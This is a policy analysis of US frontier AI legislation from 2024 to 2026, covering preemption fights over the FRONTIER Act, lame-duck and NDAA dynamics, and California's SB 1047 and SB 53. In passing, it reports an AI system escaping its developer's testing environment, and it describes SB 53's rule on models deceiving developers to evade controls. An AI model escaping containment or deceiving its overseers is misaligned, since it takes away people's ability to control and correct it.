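The six June sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with a much narrower preemption clause. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The California laws on training data and watermarking would apparently survive. Although the clause refers to "new" obligations, the summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets.

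The sponsors also strengthened the federal side. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* pointed out that they cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours, matching New York and Illinois. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and violating either could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. Developers also benefited, because no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds and the company could challenge the order at a hearing and then in court.

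The bill had three tiers of duties. All developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to publish a transparency report with each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. As of June, that duty would have applied to every developer with more than $500 million in revenue. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the new tiers for sparing smaller firms.

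Republican sponsors thus gave up the general bar on state development laws and accepted a federal power to halt a model, while the Democrats gave up the three-year limit on preemption. The July clause was narrow but had no expiry date, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that it would restrict the states permanently. ARI also objected that preemption would take effect at once, while the market for outside safety assessors would take years to build, so for a time neither the state rules nor their federal replacement might work. The bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

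Other critics also changed their minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, now called the bill the best proposal so far. *ICYMI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, credited the change to the sponsors' talks with critics. The endorsements collected in the office's *What They're Saying* came from safety campaigners and from the Foundation for American Innovation, whose policy director liked the "light-touch" approach and the single federal standard. One research group among the endorsers wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal system was ready. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, but thought passing it still looked like "a pretty heavy lift".

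The events of July don't fit a simple account of Democrats waiting for the midterms. Three Democrats were pressing for a law that autumn, and they won better terms three months before the election. The party was divided between members who wanted to bargain and leaders who were in no hurry. Democrats also could not have stalled the bill in the House, because Republicans controlled the committee and the floor schedule and could have held a markup without Lieu's approval.

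### The September Senate draft

By September three senators were negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had published no text, but Reuters reported the terms, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Stan (2026) summarises the Reuters story in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*.

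The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could contest the decision in federal court. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts on testing.

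In 2025 Cruz had backed a moratorium that would have blocked state laws without imposing any federal safety duties. Fourteen months later, if the reported terms are right, he was discussing a power to stop a company from releasing its product. If so, Republican offers had improved since March, as the report on Lieu's website had suggested they might.

The improvement can't be credited to the election alone, because fear of losing seats is only one possible reason for it. AI incidents over the summer had also alarmed members of both parties. When Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with her colleagues in July, she pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The House bill, which included its own power to halt models, had also given the senators something to match.

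Cruz's handling of the schedule also suggests that Republicans were not rushing to settle before November. He cancelled a committee markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and in September said only that one might be held later. Klobuchar was still negotiating, so Senate Democrats' hard line on surveillance did not extend to every subject.

### Trahan's revision after the election

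Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. On 19 November Trahan's office released a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep or pass laws stronger than the federal one. The bill now set a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum, a change requested in the Demand Progress letter in June.

| Date (2026) | Text | Backers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | White House framework | Trump administration | Preempts laws that impose "undue burdens", including on AI development |
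| 4 June | Great American AI Act (draft) | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Preempts laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | The same six members | Preempts duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, with no expiry date |
| September | Senate draft (reported, unpublished) | Thune and Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Overrides state AI laws; scope not public |
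| 19 November | Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan alone | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

Preemption had been shrinking since June. Trahan's critics had won a large concession in July, and ARI and others were asking for more. The timing of a further retreat in the autumn suggests that the election may have played a part, but the retreat could also have continued the earlier trend.

There is reason to think the election also contributed to the move from a federal ceiling to a floor. The July revision cut the number of subjects on which federal law would be the ceiling, but kept a ceiling on those that mattered most for frontier developers. Trahan defended that choice, praising "a single, clear national standard" for the companies, and her staff had argued in June that the states' frontier rules belonged at the federal level. Moving to a floor gave up the uniform standard, which was the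 main thing the bill had offered Republicans and the industry. It is hard to see why a sponsor who needed Republican committee chairs to take up her bill would do that. From January the chairs would be Democrats, and the objections of Lieu, the unions and the consumer groups would count for more than Obernolte's.

This is an inference from her situation, and the text fits other explanations. She may have wanted a floor all along and accepted a ceiling to get Obernolte's name on the bill. In that case, the election changed what she could realistically ask for but not her views, which is close to what the theory of delay predicts.

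Even so, the revision shows only that Democrats' demands increased, not that anyone was ready to accept them. By early December, Obernolte had still not formally joined. A Republican sponsor who accepted a floor after defeat would have been much better evidence that waiting improves the deal. Trahan's December text was stronger than the July bill but had less bipartisan support.

Whether Lieu was right to favour waiting depends partly on what Democrats could have obtained in September, which the public record does not show. If Thune and Cruz would have accepted a duty of care and a federal power to block releases, Democrats may have passed up the strongest federal AI law on offer, though accepting it would have meant giving up state laws they wanted to keep. If the talks would have failed anyway over who ran the tests, Democrats lost little by waiting. The president's veto also gave Lieu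 less leverage than a win in both chambers might suggest. Republicans still controlled both chambers until 3 January, and had a few weeks left in which to trade preemption for safety rules.

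## Lame-duck sessions and must-pass bills

Republicans had those weeks because the old Congress can pass laws until 3 January, and members who have just lost can still vote. Congress now enacts a large share of its laws in this period, so the stalemate at the election did not rule out a frontier AI law in 2026. But AI provisions had done badly at the end of both previous years.

### Why so many laws pass at the end

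Congress has held 25 lame-duck sessions since 1935, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026). Only 12 of the 32 Congresses between 1935 and 1998 held one, sometimes for a single purpose, as when the Senate returned in 1954 to censure Joseph McCarthy. Since 2000 both chambers have come back after every election, and they now do more when they return. The House met on 9 days after the 2006 election and on 28 days after the 2024 election.

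Pew Research Center's *Nothing lame about this lame duck*, published in January 2021, counted 151 laws enacted in the weeks after the 2020 election, or 44% of the 344 laws from that two-year Congress. Before 2000, a lame-duck session typically produced about a fifth of a Congress's laws. Congress enacted 148 laws after the 2022 election, according to the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive*. Of the next Congress's 274 laws, 168, or 61%, have signing dates after the 2024 election in the National Archives' *118th Congress*.

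The lame-duck share rose to 61% mostly because Congress enacted only 106 laws before the 2024 election, compared with 193 before the 2020 one. The number enacted afterwards changed much less. The percentages also overstate the importance of these sessions, since about a third of the 168 laws enacted after the 2024 election only named post offices.

Congress creates much of the year-end pressure because it rarely finishes the annual spending bills before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. It usually passes a temporary law that funds the government until December, after the election. Members must then agree on further funding or let parts of the government shut down. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress passed annual or temporary spending laws in 11 of the 13 lame-duck sessions since 2000.

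In December 2020, a government funding deadline ended a months-long standoff over pandemic relief. Congress extended funding from 11 December to 18 December, and then in short steps to 28 December, while the leaders kept talking. To get a deal, they left out a shield against pandemic lawsuits, which Republican leaders wanted, and aid to state and local governments, which Democratic leaders wanted. When time is short, the easiest deal omits whatever the two sides can't agree on, which in AI legislation has usually been preemption.

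Unfinished bills expire on 3 January, which gives their sponsors a reason to attach them to something larger. A small measure inside a large package does not need its own week of Senate debate. Congress now passes fewer, longer laws. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) put the average at around 828 per two-year Congress in the 1950s and 355 over the last five full Congresses before 2024. The December 2020 spending package was nearly 5,600 pages long in draft, according to Pew, and included measures on aircraft safety and foster care, while the 2022 defence bill included a ban on the sale of shark fins.

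*The Lame Duck Congress* (2013), a doctoral dissertation, argues that a party about to lose control will try to pass more significant laws first, especially when an election turns unified government into divided government or the reverse. In the weeks after Democrats lost the House in November 2010, Congress repealed the ban on openly gay people serving in the military and passed a major food safety law.

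An approaching election can itself delay a bill. In September 2022, the Senate sponsors of the Respect for Marriage Act, which requires the federal government and the states to recognise same-sex marriages, postponed their vote until after the midterms because they expected more Republican support then. The bill passed the Senate in late November with 12 Republican votes. It already had majority support across the two parties and a text that its sponsors had spent months negotiating. No frontier AI bill had both of these advantages in November 2026.

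### How members vote after an election

In *Partisanship, the electoral connection, and lame-duck sessions of congress, 1877-2006* (2008), the political scientists Jenkins and Nokken used lame-duck sessions to study why members follow their party. Departing members no longer need the voters or the party's leaders, while returning members have little to fear from voters for a while but still need the leaders. If departing members stray further from the party line than returning ones, pressure from the party was probably part of why they had voted with it before.

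Lame-duck sessions were a regular part of the House calendar between 1877 and 1933. Departing members moved further from the middle of their party during these sessions, and there were so many of them that leaders had much less influence. Majority leaders whose party had kept control of the next Congress still kept unwelcome bills off the floor, but those whose party had lost it often let bills pass that most of their own members opposed. Jenkins and Nokken call this a "strategic roll". The leaders let these bills pass because they expected the next majority to pass something worse.

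By this logic, Republican leaders in December 2026 might have brought up an AI compromise that most Republicans disliked, to head off a tougher Democratic bill in 2027. But such a strategic roll makes sense only if leaders fear what the next majority can enact, and President Trump can still veto its bills.

The pattern also faded after 1933, when a constitutional amendment moved the start of a new Congress from March to January. Jenkins and Nokken found that later lame-duck sessions were much like the ordinary sessions before them, and leaders were about as powerful as before the election. They think lower turnover is one reason. Turnover in 2026 was high by recent standards because Republicans lost more than 40 House seats, so departing members may have mattered more than in most of the modern sessions they studied.

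A 2014 analysis by George Mason University's Mercatus Center found that members of Congress were slightly less likely to side with their party in lame-duck sessions, and less likely to vote at all. When a party had just lost its majority in one chamber, House members cast more bipartisan votes and senators cast fewer. AI bills need votes from both parties in the Senate, so these voting patterns would not have helped them much.

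### How a provision gets into the defence bill

Sponsors of AI legislation most often try to attach it to the NDAA. The 2027 version is the 66th annual bill, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Bloomberg Government's *House Passes $901 Billion Defense Policy Authorization Bill* (2025) explains that members consider it must-pass because it authorises a year's defence spending, including pay rises for troops and military construction. No agency closes if the bill is late, but Congress passes it because it always has and because few members want to be responsible for ending the series.

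A member can propose a provision when the Armed Services Committee in either chamber marks up its version of the annual defense bill. The House committee approved its 2027 bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, after a 14-hour session, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. A member can also offer an amendment on the House floor if the Rules Committee, which the majority's leaders control, allows it. For the 2027 bill, debate is limited to 10 minutes for an amendment considered separately and 40 minutes for a block of amendments, according to *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's guide to the amendments.

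The House passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) in July 2026, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's version was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

In the last and most important step, the senior Republicans and Democrats on the two Armed Services Committees negotiate a single text, which in recent years each chamber has then voted on without changing. The negotiators can add provisions that neither chamber has passed and drop ones that a chamber did pass. In 2024 the full Senate never passed its own version, so the negotiators combined the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. They released the result on 7 December, and both chambers had approved it by 18 December.

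There is little time to object to a must-pass bill once its final text is published. In 2025, negotiators published the text of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on the evening of Sunday 7 December, after a few days' delay, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025). The House passed the 3,086-page bill three days later.

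By custom, the negotiators seek agreement from the leaders of any other committee responsible for a provision's subject before including it, so a chair can keep a provision out without a public vote. Party leaders have similar power because they decide when the finished bill reaches the floor. A president can also threaten a veto. A member whose provision is dropped this way can protest only by voting against the whole bill, including the pay rise.

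Attaching an AI bill to a must-pass bill solves the shortage of floor time, and senators who would filibuster the AI bill on its own may hesitate to filibuster the defence bill. It does not overcome a committee chair's objection. Ted Cruz has chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles most AI bills, since January 2025. In the House, attaching the FRONTIER Act to the defence bill would have required the support of the leaders of the two committees that had not acted on it since July.

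### The override of 1 January 2021

A provision that survives the negotiations is hard for the president to block. After losing the 2020 election, President Trump wanted the defence bill to repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. He also objected to a commission on renaming military sites that commemorated Confederate figures. Congress passed the bill on 11 December with the commission but without the repeal.

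Trump vetoed the annual defence bill on 23 December 2020. The House voted to override him on 28 December and the Senate did so on New Year's Day, two days before the Congress ended. He vetoed ten bills in that Congress, and this was the only one to become law. It included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up a federal programme to coordinate AI research. That act put no safety duties on developers and was not the reason for the veto. It became law over the veto because it was part of a bill that most of the president's own party still supported.

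The override also depended on when Congress sent the bill to the White House. If Congress sent the 2027 bill on Friday 18 December 2026, Trump's ten days, not counting Sundays, would end on 30 December, leaving both chambers about four days to override a veto. If Congress sent it after 22 December, the ten days would run past the end of the 119th Congress, and he could kill the bill by leaving it unsigned. The later negotiators finish, the more they have to consider what he will accept.

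### The AI bills of late 2024

In 2024 Democrats held the presidency and the Senate, and Republicans held the House. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had spent more than a year on AI. He held forums for senators and in May published a bipartisan roadmap with a goal of spending $32 billion a year on AI work outside defence. Committees were to turn the roadmap into separate bills.

The bill closest to frontier AI was the Future of AI Innovation Act, from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. It would have given a legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the government's standards agency to test advanced models. The institute could not compel companies to do anything, and the industry supported the bill. Other bills covered AI auditing and federal testing.

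None of these bills passed. That December, according to Axios, Schumer told the Senate that he and Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election and abandoned more than a year's work. Republicans had just won the presidency and both chambers. A party that is sure of taking control within weeks has little reason to accept the old majority's terms, so the timing fits the theory of strategic disagreement well.

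Schumer's account leaves out some earlier problems. The Commerce Committee had rescheduled its votes on AI bills several times. Cruz already opposed the Safety Institute bill, which he saw as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. At a committee meeting, he proposed replacing it with a ten-year moratorium on President Biden's AI executive order and anything similar, but no other senator supported him. The election then made Cruz the committee's next chair. He and a few other Republicans were able to keep the AI bills out of the must-pass legislation, although many in their party did not object to the bills.

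Young planned to reintroduce the bill in 2025 and offered to change its name if that would help. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but Congress did not write it into law. Waiting had let Republicans avoid endorsing a Biden programme but had not brought them an AI law of their own.

Another AI measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, came closer to passing. It was part of a spending deal that the leaders of both parties announced on 17 December 2024. President-elect Trump opposed the deal, and on 20 December the House passed a much shorter bill that left out the act and most of the other additions. Hardly anyone in Congress objected to the act itself, and both chambers had passed it on its own by the end of April 2025. The Safety Institute bill, by contrast, had a small group of determined opponents, one of whom was about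 to chair the committee it had to go through.

### Two defeats for preemption in 2025

In 2025 Republicans tried twice to use a must-pass bill to block state AI laws. Neither attempt came in a lame-duck session.

In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget reconciliation bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senate rules limit reconciliation to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on new federal money for broadband. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the House's ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and withdrew her support a day later. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

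The vote makes opposition to the moratorium look more unanimous than it was, because Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear that he would lose. But senators had plainly decided that the moratorium was not worth delaying the bill. Trump wanted to sign the bill, which contained most of his tax and spending agenda, by 4 July, and he signed it that day without the moratorium.

In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the defence bill for 2026, and Trump publicly urged them to do it. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed the idea, as did some Republican governors and most Democrats in Congress. Republicans could not have passed the bill alone. In the final House vote, 197 Republicans and 115 Democrats supported it, according to *$900 Billion NDAA* (2025), a report published by Military.com. By early December the leaders had dropped the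 idea and said they would look for another bill to add preemption to.

The negotiators also removed the GAIN AI Act, an export restriction that the Senate had included in the version of the defence bill it passed in October. The act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". The White House resisted it, according to The Hill's newsletter, which the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also lobbied against it.

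On 11 December, the day after the House passed the defence bill, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. In a post that the newsletter quoted, he complained that the country's lead in AI would not last with "50 States, many of them bad actors" involved in making the rules. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. It also threatened some of the broadband funding for states with such laws and asked for the legislative proposals that became the March 2026 framework. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump still needed Congress or the courts to block these laws.

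AI provisions failed in the 2024 lame-duck session and again at the year-end deadline in December 2025, so the lame duck cannot be the main explanation. The second deadline fell in the middle of a Congress, when the next federal election was eleven months away and unfinished bills carried over into 2026. In both years, people who could keep an AI provision out of a must-pass bill did so, and the bill's managers preferred losing the provision to risking the bill.

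### The defence bill for 2027

In mid-October 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a bill the House had passed with one that only a Senate committee had approved. As in 2024, negotiators would make most of the decisions. By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include three bills on AI chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

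| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell processors to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese firms' remote use of such chips abroad; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Leaders had agreed to include it |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Leaders had agreed to include it |
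| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign-made chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allied countries to adopt similar controls | Leaders had agreed to include it, with softer rules on servicing |
| Antitrust exemption for AI companies | Let competing companies cooperate on AI safety with less risk of an antitrust case | Senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year; its place in the final text was unclear |

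The last approval came from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Politico's reporting in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, he chaired a televised hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggled chips.

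The election does not seem to have been the main reason for this change since 2025. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that supporters were already trying to put the three bills into the defence bill. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset, which Huang disputes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes how the scandal increased pressure from both parties for stricter export controls in the year-end bill. In mid-November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chair released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then.

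Nvidia's opposition had also weakened, at least in public. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind both the GAIN AI Act and the AI Overwatch Act, said that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill a year earlier and that Huang now claimed to support it. Elizabeth Warren, a leading Democrat on the committee, backed all three measures. The chip bills now had support from both parties and no important chair still opposed to them, a combination the AI bills of 2024 had lacked.

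The scandal probably helped to persuade Scott, though his reasons are not public. The deadline also mattered, because without the defence bill the three measures would have needed their own floor time in the last month of a Congress, or would have had to start again in January. Exchange Monitor's *House passes $900.6 billion fiscal ‘26 NDAA, bill now heads to Senate* noted in a sidebar that two senior Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee, Rob Wittman of Virginia and Mike Turner of Ohio, had lost their seats in November. They could still vote on the final text.

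The three chip bills restrict hardware sales to other countries and would not require any American developer to test a model or report an incident, so they are not frontier AI bills. Trump might object to them, since his administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. If he vetoed the defence bill over the chip bills, Congress would face a choice like the one in 2020, with even more popular provisions at stake.

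The antitrust exemption would affect frontier developers more directly. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so AI companies that jointly agreed to delay a risky model could be sued. In September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that the idea had taken on new importance as the argument over AI safety grew in Washington. An exemption would allow companies to cooperate without requiring them to, but it could still be useful because companies have cited antitrust risk as a reason for caution about joint safety commitments.

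Republicans had good reasons to try again to add preemption. They were about to lose control of both chambers, and the September talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had outlined a trade in which federal safety duties would replace state laws. Faisal's account of the chip deal does not mention state AI laws. The final defence bill would again need Democratic votes, certainly in the Senate and probably in the House. Democrats had refused preemption a year earlier, even without the prospect of a majority, and would presumably have wanted strong safety duties in return for accepting it. The negotiators had only days to write those duties and get the committee chairs to agree to them.

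Bloomberg had reported that the leaders might release the text that week. Members would then have little chance to amend it, so a frontier AI provision left out would probably have to wait for the 120th Congress.

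## California: one bill vetoed in 2024, another signed in 2025

California's legislators also face end-of-session deadlines, but they can pass a frontier AI bill on its own by simple majority. It then goes to the governor, whose veto is in practice final. On 29 September 2024, Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the first frontier AI bill to reach him, and he signed the second exactly a year later. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat who ran for Congress in 2026, wrote both. The two bills are easier to compare than any pair of federal ones because they had the same author and went to the same governor.

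### California's clock

The legislature meets in two-year sessions that begin in the December after each even-year election. It has to finish passing bills by mid-September in the first year and by 31 August in the second. A bill left unfinished in the first year can usually resume in January. If it hasn't passed by the second deadline, it dies, and its author has to start again in the next session.

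The governor normally has 12 days to act on a bill, but longer for those that arrive at the end of the legislative year. Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* gives the 2024 deadline as 30 September, and *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, gives the 2025 deadline as 12 October. Unlike a president at the end of a Congress, the governor cannot block a bill by ignoring it, because a bill that is neither signed nor vetoed becomes law.

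Most bills reach California's governor near the end of the legislative session. In 2019, Newsom received 1,042 bills and acted on 740 of them in the last month, according to the *Legislative Update* (2019) from IIABCal, an insurance brokers' association. Its percentages imply that he vetoed about one in six. Because of this schedule, a California governor decides the year's most contested bills in September or early October, which in an even year is five to nine weeks before a general election.

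Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. The legislature has not overridden one since around 1980, although Democrats now hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers. In even-numbered years, members have also gone home when the vetoes arrive. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) shows the chamber already in "Final Recess" on 20 September 2024, as that year's veto messages were coming in. To override one, members would have had to return during a campaign and vote against their own party's governor.

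### SB 1047 in 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, in the second year of the session, so he had less than seven months to pass it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered companies that spent $10 million modifying such a model.

*SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises what the vetoed bill would have required. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut down the whole system, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. Companies that rent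 out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

The vetoed bill would have allowed fines if a model killed or injured people, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger. The developer could have faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later offence. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order. Legal Dive reported that the audits would have been annual, starting in 2026.

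Legislators amended the bill ten times, according to the official history reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener made the largest changes in mid-August, two weeks before the deadline, and Bustamante explained in a European legal newsletter that they were a response to the industry. Wiener dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the penalty for perjury. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, appointed by the governor and the legislature, would oversee the law instead, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

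The bill still faced opposition after the changes. The Senate had passed the original version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the August changes, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

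Some of the most prominent opponents were Democrats in Congress. On 15 August Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes much of San Jose, and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They objected that it focused on extreme, hypothetical risks, relied on safety standards that nobody had yet written, and would discourage companies from publishing their models for others to build on. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, opposed it the next day, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

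These members had little to fear from voters that election season, since two of the eight who signed the letter were retiring and the other six and Pelosi held safe seats. Several represented Silicon Valley or neighbouring areas, whose companies and donors would have had strong views on the bill in any year. Opposition from such well-known Democrats gave Newsom political cover to reject a bill from his own party's legislators.

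### The veto

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. He vetoed it on 29 September, one day before his deadline and just over five weeks before the presidential election.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system and leave out small systems that made critical decisions.

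Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was still developing its guidance. He did not mention the fines, the audits, the shutdown requirement or the election.

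Wiener called the veto a "setback" and complained that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, thanked the governor and said it expected more work on AI standards in 2025 (CalChamber, 2024).

### The working group and SB 53

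On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The experts became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, the former state Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

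The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks and that outsiders be able to check those disclosures, an approach it called "trust but verify". As a comparison, it cited tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. The group also wanted developers to report serious incidents and whistleblowers to be protected when they reveal dangerous conduct that breaks a company's own safety policy but no law. It advised lawmakers to focus on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines.

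Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the report was published, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier developers, because the bill then mainly protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, after the report came out.

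The final bargaining took place in the last two weeks of the session. In amendments of 2 and 5 September, legislators

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue at which a developer counts as "large" from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers
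- excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections
- barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

The committee's staff warned on 11 September that these changes had gone into print so late that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 the next day, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 that night, as the year's session ended.

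The law requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish basic facts about each new model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law sets no safety standard of its own. Each company decides what its framework will contain, and the state can fine a company that doesn't follow its framework.

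Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over one counts only if someone is killed or hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts even without an injury, if it does so in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Anthropic supported SB 53, telling the committee that the bill worked through disclosure, unlike the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Unions, child-safety groups and AI safety organisations also supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a tech trade group, opposed it. The state Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations said they would oppose it unless legislators made further changes, such as adding a 60-day period to correct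 violations. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not listed as supporters or opponents, but some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last attempt to stop the bill, according to Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

Newsom received the bill on 23 September and signed it six days later. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the working group's report a roadmap and pointed to the lack of national AI safety standards. He said that if Congress adopted standards at least as strong as California's, the state should bring its law into line with them. SB 53 already allows for this in one area, incident reporting, where the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule.

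### The two bills side by side

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Prevent critical harm, be able to shut a model down, hire an auditor, withhold unreasonably risky models | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents |
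| Liability | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute if a model causes harm, 30% for repeat offences | Up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure rules or the developer's own framework |
| Industry position | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic cautiously favourable | Anthropic in favour; trade groups opposed or wanted changes |
| Final votes | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 |
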